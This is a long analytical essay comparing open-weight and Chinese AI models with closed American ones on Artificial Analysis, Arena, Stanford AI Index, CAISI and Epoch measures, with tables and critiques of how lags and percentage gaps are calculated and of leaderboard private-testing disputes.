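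| Open-weight model | Closed model that had reached its level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |

The first lag is the longest in the data and the second, DeepSeek V4 Pro's, is the shortest. V4 Pro was still 11 points behind GPT-5.5, which came out in the same week. Its lag was short despite this gap because closed models were improving very fast on these tests. They reached V4 Pro's 44 points in mid-February, GLM-5.2's 51 in early March and 60 in June, a gain of 16 points in less than four months. At that rate, gaining 11 points takes about two and a half months.

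The estimated lag also depends on how the months are counted. In a June talk transcribed in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron gave a much wider range, saying open-weight models have stayed "roughly three to nine months behind" since mid-2023. He said Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out in November and December 2025. Counting from those release dates puts V4 Pro four to five months behind, about twice yaroslavvb's figure. CAISI, using different tests, put it eight months behind.

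The 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 is the least reliable of yaroslavvb's figures, because small scoring quirks can change the order of old models with very low scores. One part of the index rewards models for not making up answers, and a weak model can gain as much as 4 points there by declining to answer. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with four options, random guessing earns 25 per cent, or 1.5 index points. Gains of this size can reorder models with 10 points, though they hardly matter between models with 50. yaroslavvb had to remove one model, Solar Mini, by hand because its score put it above several open-weight models that were clearly stronger at the time. The same kind of error in a closed model's score would shift the date from which a lag is measured, possibly by months.

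Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend in open models' lag since summer 2024 and found that it would reach zero on that date. The title is a joke, though. Dborin then repeated the calculation for 18 separate measures published by Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately.

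The lag on the index can shrink while the average of the lags on individual tests stays flat, because the index combines scores before the lag is calculated. A test on which models have gained 50 percentage points has far more influence on the total than an equally weighted test on which they have gained 5. Averaging the lags gives both tests the same influence. The steady five-month average seems the better guide to how far behind open-weight models are in general, although it counts a narrow test as much as a broad one.

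### Version 5: from 3 points to 12

The firm changed the index twice more in September. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), that version also doubled the share of tests with private questions or answers to 40 per cent, to make the index harder for developers to game. Version 4.3 replaced two agent tests.

Version 5, released on 27 October, raised the private share to 60 per cent and gave two new tests a weight of 15 per cent each. In FrontierCode 2.0, a model changes the code of a real software project and succeeds only if the project's maintainers would accept the change. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of scientific research tasks done at the command line. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the open-weight gap had widened from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46.

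Most of the component scores for these two models are public, so we can see where the 12 points come from. Kimi K3.1 Pro's FrontierCode score comes from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
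| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| The other five tests | 50% | – | – | about 0.5 points |

Four tests that were new or revised in version 5 account for nearly the whole gap. On the other half of the index, the two models score about the same overall, give or take a point for rounding. That half includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model.

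Harder science and harder questions explain at least as much of the jump as the larger share of private tests does. Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which are both outside the private 60 per cent, contribute 6.9 of the 12 points. HLE-Diamond is a refined version of an exam that has been public since early 2025, so developers had plenty of time to tune their models to the original. The larger share of private tests may also have contributed, because open-weight models tend to do worse on them, as Epoch had noted. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones.

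The 12-point gap also depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. Among models that people could download that day, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 tied for first with 32 points, 26 behind Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, as 杨 notes, so this larger gap was due to last about a week. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis announced that a closed model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place overall.

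The gap also depends on how much computing effort a model uses. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its maximum setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs about a tenth as much per task. The published gap compares models at their best settings, so a customer who runs the closed model at a cheaper setting gets a much smaller lead, or none.

### The Progress Index

Alongside version 5, the firm launched the Progress Index to track models over time on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory (IRT) estimate of general capability across the firm's evaluations. Adding a hard test doesn't necessarily lower scores on such a scale, whereas the move to version 4.0 in January did lower scores on the Intelligence Index. The firm plots the Progress Index for open-weight and closed models and for individual countries, but doesn't give the lag in months for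 either comparison.

A similar calculation from August 2026 does give one. The blogger datamager recovered old versions of the firm's leaderboard from the Internet Archive and fitted the scores from four versions of the index to a single scale, on which OpenAI's o1 has 1,200 points. Each model keeps its first score, and new tests and models are fitted around the existing ones. This avoids the shifts that occur when Epoch refits its index, but an early mistake stays in the scale.

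On this scale, the open-weight frontier reached GPT-5's level of 1,571 points in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5 came out. This agrees well with Epoch's scores. Kimi K2.5, released that month, was 5.7 months behind at release if catch-up is judged by comparing those scores directly.

By August, datamager's estimate and Epoch's had diverged. datamager puts Kimi K3 54 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, the smallest gap in its data, which begin in 2023. At the two rates of progress datamager considers, 302 and 519 points a year, that gap equals about one to two months. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it came out. Both figures come from fitted scales, which measure only what their tests contain. Because Kimi K3 is both Chinese and open-weight, each figure estimates the US–China gap as well as the open-weight gap.

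### What the average hides

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that reducing the gap to one number is misleading because it hides which abilities open-weight models have matched. The industry's focus shifts every 12 to 18 months. It has moved from chat and mathematics to coding, and is now moving towards specialised work in fields such as law and accounting. Leading American companies pay heavily for training tasks in the new areas, and the companies that trail them, often Chinese, buy similar material later at a steep discount. Open-weight models can then catch up on the abilities the index measures while falling behind on those it doesn't measure yet.

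Dborin's lags for separate areas fit this account, with coding almost level and most other areas slipping. The results from version 5 of the index fit it too. In April, Lambert wrote that developers could keep up on any task that could be turned into a test in the index. When the firm changed the tests six months later, the gap quadrupled, and almost all of the gap came from new or revised tests.

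There are good replies, some of which Lambert concedes. The firm publishes the component scores, so readers can find weak spots that the overall score doesn't show. On 30 April, when the overall gap was 6 points, it reported that the leading open-weight models were 15 to 18 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a command-line test and 15 to 23 behind on CritPt. Lambert suspects that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but calls it naive to attribute their results to that alone. Lambert also says that open-weight models do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests. The index can overstate how capable closed models are, too. Lambert gives Gemini 3 as an example of a model with superb scores but little practical use as an agent.

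Results are mixed for office work, where Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle. In June, GLM-5.2 was rated 1,524 on the new version of GDPval-AA, nearly the same as GPT-5.5, which was rated 1,531 and was less than two months old. But Claude Fable 5 was rated 1,818, so GLM-5.2 should win about one in six comparisons against it.

One of Lambert's complaints is that, in everyday use, open-weight models cope less well with long contexts and their users have to restart agent sessions more often. This would be hard to check with any of these scores. AA-Briefcase simulates projects that last several weeks, but each task is a separate run, and a model never has to build on its own earlier work. For later tasks, the firm may give every model the same set of earlier results. A model that loses track of what it is doing after a few days of continuous work could still score well.

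## Arena ratings and Stanford's AI Index: a gap of 2.7 per cent

Stanford's AI Index reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, and called the gap "effectively closed". The percentage comes from Arena ratings and has no useful meaning, but the underlying lead of 39 rating points implies that voters should prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The Chinese model was about three months behind when it joined Arena. In November 2026 the gap was 39 points again, but by then the best Chinese model was more than nine months behind.

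### From votes to ratings

Besides picking the better answer, an Arena visitor can call a tie or mark both answers as bad, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The site chooses which two models compete. Arena can't simply count wins, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look stronger than it is. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each model a rating R and assuming that, leaving ties aside,

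chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 400-point lead should win 91 per cent. Epoch's formula has the same S-shaped curve, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating.

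As with Epoch's benchmarks, a chain of other comparisons must link two models that have never been compared directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) lists two further conditions: the votes must be an unbiased sample, and preferences must be consistent, so that if model A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C.

Voters also tend to like long answers with headings and bullet points. Arena's "style control" adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the formula, which separates the effect of these features on votes from the effect of the model itself. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a similar correction from May 2026, when the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Voters in those chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been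 talking to. Such corrections can only remove the effects of features that someone has measured.

### What the percentage measures

The 2.7 per cent figure is the 39-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. This percentage is arbitrary because Arena ratings, like temperatures in Celsius, have no natural zero. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so Arena could subtract 1,000 from all of them without changing any predictions. The two models would then have 503 and 464 points, and the same gap would be 8.4 per cent. Subtracting 1,400 instead would make it 61 per cent.

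Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives two percentages for closed models' 49-point lead over open-weight models, 3.3 per cent in the chapter's highlights and 3.4 per cent in the main text. The lower figure results from dividing the lead by the leading model's rating, and the higher from dividing it by the trailing model's.

Win rates avoid the problem. The last column of this table applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the AI Index's gaps.

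| Date | Comparison | Gap in points | AI Index percentage | Expected win rate of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Closed against open-weight | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| August 2024 | Closed against open-weight | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| February 2025 | US against China | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | US against China | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| March 2026 | Closed against open-weight | 49 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 57% |

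The February 2025 row shows when DeepSeek-R1 "briefly matched" the top American model, OpenAI's o1, according to the AI Index. By March 2026 the gap in points was eight times as large, but still small in terms of votes. The "effectively closed" US–China gap and the "reopened" open-weight gap differ by about one vote in a hundred.

"Effectively closed" is a fair description of the gap as an ordinary user would notice it. Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was 17 points behind OpenAI's best model, which was 22 points behind Anthropic's, and few people would say that OpenAI was no longer competitive. But a vote split of 56 to 44 doesn't show whether the Chinese model could do the same work.

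### Thirty-nine points in months

Arena's changelog records when each model joined the ranking, so we can convert the gap into months. Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview joined on 15 February 2026. The oldest American model that Stanford HAI ranks above it, xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, joined on 17 November 2025. The passing-date count gives a lag of three months. The matched-model count gives nearly the same result, because the models ranked just above and below Dola-Seed are two versions of Claude Opus 4.5 that joined on 26 November. By mid-March the passing-date lag had grown to about four months.

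GLM-5, the best open-weight model, joined the Arena on 11 February. Closed models had passed its level by 17 November at the latest, so it lagged by at least 2.8 months. The lag may have been longer, because the published ranking covers only the top 15 models, and an older closed model below those could also have been ahead of GLM-5.

These dates are approximate, because a model can join Arena some days after its release and Dola-Seed was only a few points from its neighbours. But a lag of three to four months is close to Epoch's estimate of four months for open-weight models in the same spring, so the measurements behind "effectively closed" and "four months behind" nearly agree. CAISI's estimate of eight months is well outside that range.

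### The 2025 edition and the newspapers

A year earlier, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reported that the American lead on Arena fell from 9.26 per cent in January 2024 to 1.70 per cent in February 2025. The February ratings were 1,385 and 1,362, a gap of 23 points. The 2026 edition puts the gap that month at 5 points. It uses ratings with style control, which Arena did not yet apply by default in early 2025, and this probably explains most of the difference. On the older ratings, DeepSeek-R1 did not quite match the American leader that month.

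The 2025 edition also compared the countries' best scores on four benchmarks. Each gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of questions that the models got right.

| Benchmark | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval (short coding problems) | 31.6 | 3.7 |

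This narrowing happened partly because the tests had become too easy. In an example from the 2026 edition, two OpenAI models were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on a harder version, MMLU-Pro. The American lead of 0.3 points on MMLU at the end of 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how close the two countries' models were.

In April 2026, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) used some of these benchmark figures in covering the new report. It said the gap had collapsed to 2.7 per cent from "17.5-31.6 percentage points in May 2023". The older figures are differences in test scores and the newer one is a ratio of Arena ratings, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. The benchmark figures are also for the end of 2023, not May 2023, which is when the Arena charts in the 2026 edition begin. The range is wrong too,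 because it uses the first and last numbers in Stanford's list and leaves out the lowest, 13.5.

Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, used only Arena ratings. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, so voters should have preferred GPT-4 at least 85 per cent of the time. The AI Index's method would put that lead at more than 30 per cent. The mixed comparison therefore didn't exaggerate how far the gap had closed since May 2023, but it misled readers about what had been measured, because "2.7 per cent" next to a list of test scores looks like 2.7 per cent fewer correct answers.

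### The dispute over private testing

If a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best rating, that rating will usually be too high. Singh and colleagues alleged in April 2025 that Arena let a handful of large companies do this. They found 27 private Meta models on the site shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which had entered its own models on Arena.

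The trick works even if all the versions are equally good. Luck affects every rating because each depends on a limited number of votes, and the highest of several ratings probably reflects more good luck than the others. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model. One got 1,069 points and the other got 1,052, with four other models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two ratings were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a developer would be exploiting luck within that margin. LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is better. It calculated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes gives a boost of about 11 points, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 50 points from only 20 versions, but LMArena objected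 that they had themselves chosen the spread between the versions, and that this choice determined the result.

LMArena's figure of 11 points can be checked roughly. The expected boost from picking the highest-rated of several equally good versions is the standard error of a rating multiplied by a number that grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 2.0 for 27 versions to 2.25 for 50. In November 2026, an Arena model with about 4,000 votes had a margin of 10 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 5 if this is the usual 95 per cent margin. Fifty versions would then add about 11 points, and Meta's 27 would add about 10. Ten points is about a quarter of the 39-point gap, so such luck could reorder neighbouring models but not produce the whole gap.

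The remaining dispute is mostly about versions that really are different. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059 points. LMArena thinks a good benchmark should help developers find the version people like best. Singh and colleagues see this as tuning a model to Arena. There is some support for their view in the case of Llama 4. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data and so has an interest in the matter, reports that when someone asked the Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick for the time, it produced bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question. Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed the accusation that it used special variants to improve its ranking.

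Singh and colleagues also argue that large developers learn from the requests Arena sends to their models. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent lifted its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 requests. LMArena points out that an AI model judges Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show the same gain on Arena itself. I still expect some gain there, since the requests come from the same users.

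The two sides are closer on how much of the data goes to open models. LMArena complained that the researchers had put the share at 8.8 per cent, and said the true figure was 40.9 per cent. The paper now gives 29.7 per cent for open-weight models and 8.9 per cent for fully open-source ones, or 38.6 per cent together.

This matters for the AI Index because the companies that benefited most were large American ones, mainly with closed models. If their advantages still inflate their ratings, the true leads of American and closed models on Arena are smaller than 39 and 49 points. However, LMArena says any developer may test privately, so Chinese companies could use the same methods. Since September 2025, Arena has also labelled an anonymously tested model's rating as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

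### Late 2026: the same points, a longer lag

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) publishes Arena's ratings every week. The table combines figures from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) with the October ratings that 杨 (2026) reported in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*.

| Period | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 |
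| 27 July to 2 August | Claude Fable 5, 1,509 | Qwen3.8-Max, 1,496 | 13 |
| 12 to 18 October | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,525 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 37 |
| 16 to 22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 39 |

The 13-point gap was partly due to early votes. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max joined on the last day of that week with 1,496 points, according to IT之家, but by November it had more than 40,000 votes and its score had fallen to 1,484. The latest gap is also uncertain, by about 11 points either way, mostly because Gemini 4 Carbon was new. Kimi K3, which entered the overall top ten in July, is open-weight, so the gap between closed and open-weight models in November was at most 39 points, ten fewer than in March.

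Chinese models did much worse when the gap was measured in months. Claude Opus 4.6 still had 1,503 points in November, so the scale seems to have been stable. It had joined Arena on 6 February, and Kimi K3 was still 15 points below it. The Chinese lag on 22 November was therefore at least nine and a half months, compared with about four months in March, when the gap in points was the same. Even in early August, when the gap was only 13 points, Qwen3.8-Max was behind a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was almost six months old.

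The lag grew because the American frontier had gained only 6 points from March to the start of August. When the frontier moves this slowly, a small change in a rating can also change the lag a lot. A Chinese model with 1,507 points, 19 more than Kimi K3, would have been ahead of every American model in the November top ten that joined before Gemini 4 Argon. Argon joined on 30 September, so the lag would have been less than two months.

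American models improved during that half-year in ways that these votes don't reflect. On Artificial Analysis' index, the best score for a closed model rose from 51 in early March to 60 in June, when Claude Fable 5 came out. On Arena in November, Claude Fable 5 was one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 was level with it.

Votes are good evidence of what people like on everyday requests. New requests arrive constantly, so developers can't learn the questions in advance, and the voters resemble the people who will use the models. But when both models can handle a request, voters choose by taste, and when a request is very hard, many can't tell which answer is right. Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that leaderboards of this kind measure how persuasive answers are to typical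 users rather than performance on long tasks with real consequences.

Arena's rankings for more demanding work show larger gaps. In the same November week, Claude Fable 5.2 led Alibaba's Qwen4 Max by 73 points at building web pages, which should give it about 60 per cent of the votes. Arena's ranking of agents, launched in June, also uses signs of success such as whether users download the files or have to correct the model. In that ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 had a net improvement score of 27.4 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent for Qwen4 Max, the best Chinese model.

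The general ranking can also disagree with the test-based indices about American models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined the ranking in September and was tied for first place on Epoch's index in October, but no OpenAI model was in the ranking's top ten in November.

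## Government tests and unpublished questions: about eight months

CAISI tests models on difficult tasks whose results it can check, and it keeps some of the questions unpublished, whereas Arena's voters judge answers to whatever they happened to ask. From these tests, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July 2026, it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed as well as an American model that was six months older.

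Most of V4 Pro's deficit came from three of the nine tests. On the other six, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old. How much to trust the eight-month estimate depends largely on what those three tests measure.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains:

- **Mathematics:** three sets of problems from competitions for advanced school students (OTIS-AIME, PUMaC and SMT).
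- **Natural sciences:** GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience, which includes olympiad problems.
- **Software engineering:** SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real faults in public software projects, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.
- **Cybersecurity:** CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles.
- **Abstract reasoning:** the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

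CAISI committed to this suite before it had results. Two of the benchmarks use unpublished questions. CAISI wrote one of them, PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the questions for the other, ARC-AGI-2, off the internet, but calls the set "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen them.

From the results, CAISI estimates a capability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task, using the formula

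chance that model i solves task j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θi − δj)))

This is Epoch's formula without the slope, also called the one-parameter form of item response theory. The five domains count equally in the fit, as do the benchmarks within each domain, so that the 285 hacking puzzles don't outweigh the 30 questions of OTIS-AIME. CAISI fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks together to place older models on the same scale.

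CAISI reports capability in points, and 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, as on Arena. V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260, each give or take about 28. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points means that its odds are

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

times as good. It should solve 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. Opus 4.6 has about three times V4 Pro's odds.

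By CAISI's formula, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 14 times V4 Pro's, but the difference in odds over a whole test is smaller. On CTF-Archive, where the gap is widest, GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent and V4 Pro 32, a fivefold difference in odds. The difference shrinks because a test mixes easy and hard tasks, and both models solve most of the easy ones and fail most of the very hard ones. On a hypothetical test with equal numbers of tasks at difficulties of 400, 1,030 and 1,660 points, GPT-5.5 would solve 62 per cent and V4 Pro 38 per cent by the same formula, which is less than a threefold difference in odds.

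### Two months, three to six, or eight

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggest that V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performs like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presents this as a discrepancy between DeepSeek's marketing and an outside evaluation.

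DeepSeek's written claim was more modest. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, says that V4 Pro beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek infers from this that it trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". On the company's internal agent tests, the model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

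So the two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's scores, and the lag estimates from DeepSeek and CAISI differ by two to five months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats DeepSeek's estimate as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. DeepSeek has an incentive to understate its lag, so three months is a sensible lower limit for this model.

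### Level on six tests, far behind on three

CAISI published the score on each test, so we can see where V4 Pro fell behind. The weights in this table come from applying CAISI's rule that every domain counts equally to these nine tests alone. The averages weight every test equally.

| Test | Weight | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 74% | 79% | 73% | 81% |
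| FrontierScience | 10% | 74% | 72% | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10% | 90% | 91% | 87% | 96% |
| Three mathematics tests | 20% | 96% | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| **Average of these six** | 50% | **88%** | **87%** | **85%** | **92%** |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 32% | 46% | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | 10% | 44% | 60% | 41% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 46% | 63% | – | 79% |
| **Average of these three** | 50% | **41%** | **56%** | – | **76%** |

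With these weights, V4 Pro is 20 percentage points behind GPT-5.5, and the last three tests account for 18 of those points. They also account for its entire gap with Opus 4.6. These three are a third of the tests but carry half the weight, because CTF-Archive and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their domain, while the three mathematics tests share a single domain.

The six tests hardly separate any of the models, so they don't show that V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 or that the other three tests are outliers. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, averages 85 per cent on the six, and GPT-5.5 averages 92. On the mathematics tests a single question is worth two or three percentage points, so V4 Pro's lead over Opus 4.6 there amounts to a question or two per test. A suite of only such easy tests would have shown almost no gap between any two good models.

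One of the three harder tests, ARC-AGI-2, points to a lag of less than eight months. V4 Pro scored 46 per cent on it, 17 points behind Opus 4.6, but closed models had improved so fast that 46 per cent would have been close to the best score in the world five months earlier, in November 2025.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the match with GPT-5

An earlier evaluation helps show where the rest of the eight-month lag lies. CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI gave no lag in months, and a single figure would have been awkward because Kimi was more than five months behind on agentic work but close to the frontier in mathematics. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, beat Kimi on all three agentic tests, solving 67 per cent of SWE-Bench Verified to Kimi's 56. Kimi scored 84 per cent on OTIS-AIME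 to Opus 4's 67. It also beat Opus 4 on GPQA and came out slightly ahead of GPT-5 on SMT.

That table includes GPT-5, which CAISI later matched with V4 Pro. Four of the table's tests appear in both evaluations, and V4 Pro scores higher than GPT-5 on all four.

| Test | GPT-5 (tested in 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (tested in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA | 87% | 90% |
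| OTIS-AIME | 92% | 97% |
| SMT | 92% | 96% |

CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two evaluations, so the differences are approximate. But if V4 Pro is ahead on these four tests and was only five months behind on ARC-AGI-2, other tests must bring its overall result down to GPT-5's level. The most likely are PortBench and the cybersecurity tests. GPT-5 was strong in cybersecurity, scoring 74 per cent on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40 per cent. Neither table gives GPT-5's score on PortBench or CTF-Archive, so outsiders can't complete the comparison.

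Epoch's independent index supports CAISI's match. V4 Pro later scored 149.2 on it, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, the first closed model to score higher than V4 Pro. V4 Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, so that was its lag at release by this measure.

However, V4 Pro was probably not the best Chinese model that week. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0 on Epoch's index, just above GPT-5 Pro. The first closed model to pass that score was Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. The two Chinese models are less than two points apart, but they fall on either side of GPT-5, so their lags differ by more than three months.

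### GLM-5.2: six months overall, four in cybersecurity

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) compares the model with the American releases it most resembles but does not calculate how many months it trails them.

| Chinese model | CAISI's closest American match | Age of the match |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 overall (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
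| GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |

GLM-5.2 scores slightly higher than V4 Pro, averaging 76.8 per cent against 75.3 on the eight tests given to both. This is a small step, whereas going from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 in under two months would be a big one for Chinese developers. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scores two points lower than V4 Pro, well within the margin of error. Its only clear gain is on CTF-Archive, where it scored 39 per cent.

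CAISI had changed the test suite in the meantime. The July report drops ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, and adds a cybersecurity test called ExploitBench. The four remaining domains carry equal weight. CAISI also drew its trend lines through frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, with 15 benchmarks in the fit instead of 16. It is hard to say how much of the fall in the estimated gap, from eight months to six, is due to GLM-5.2 and how much to the new suite.

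ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen markers record how far it gets, from crashing the program to running its own code. GLM-5.2 reached 21 per cent of the markers, GPT-5.5 reached 41 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57 per cent.

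These differences are large for a four-month lag because the American frontier was moving quickly. The best American score on CTF-Archive rose from 46 per cent with Opus 4.6 in February to 71 per cent with GPT-5.5 in April. Britain's AI Security Institute has also measured the cybersecurity lag. In July it tested Kimi K3 with CAISI, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model significantly below the latest leading models.

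The gap for an ordinary user may be smaller than these figures suggest. To measure the American models' maximum capabilities, CAISI switched off system-level safeguards that are on in the public versions. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

### Seventeen benchmarks, private and public

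CAISI's two held-out tests are too few to show whether lags are generally longer on unpublished questions. *How far behind are open models?* covers eight private and nine public benchmarks, mostly using data collected by Epoch. It found lags of eight to ten months on the private benchmarks and four to six months on the public ones. Ihle, who runs WeirdML, one of the private benchmarks, announced the results on 28 May (Ihle 2026).

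On most benchmarks, the researchers set a threshold at every 5 per cent and record how many months after the first closed model an open-weight model reached it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025. The researchers record a lag of 4.3 months for each of these thresholds and date it to R1's release. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around that time and has grown since.

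This count can give a longer lag than one based only on a model's final score. It measures how long the gaps that open-weight models have just closed had lasted, which differs slightly from the age of the matching closed model. In reply to a reader, Ihle agreed that if V4 Pro's 46 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 were an official result, it would close gaps of about five months at the higher thresholds and eight or nine at the lower ones, because no open-weight model had got that far before. The study would count the older gaps too.

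There are only about 110 data points, or six or seven per benchmark, spread over three years. They are not fully independent, since one strong release can supply points on several benchmarks. Today's estimate depends on the few most recent points. The researchers excluded a threshold if the data lacked an important model that would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made these decisions first, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to restore an excluded point.

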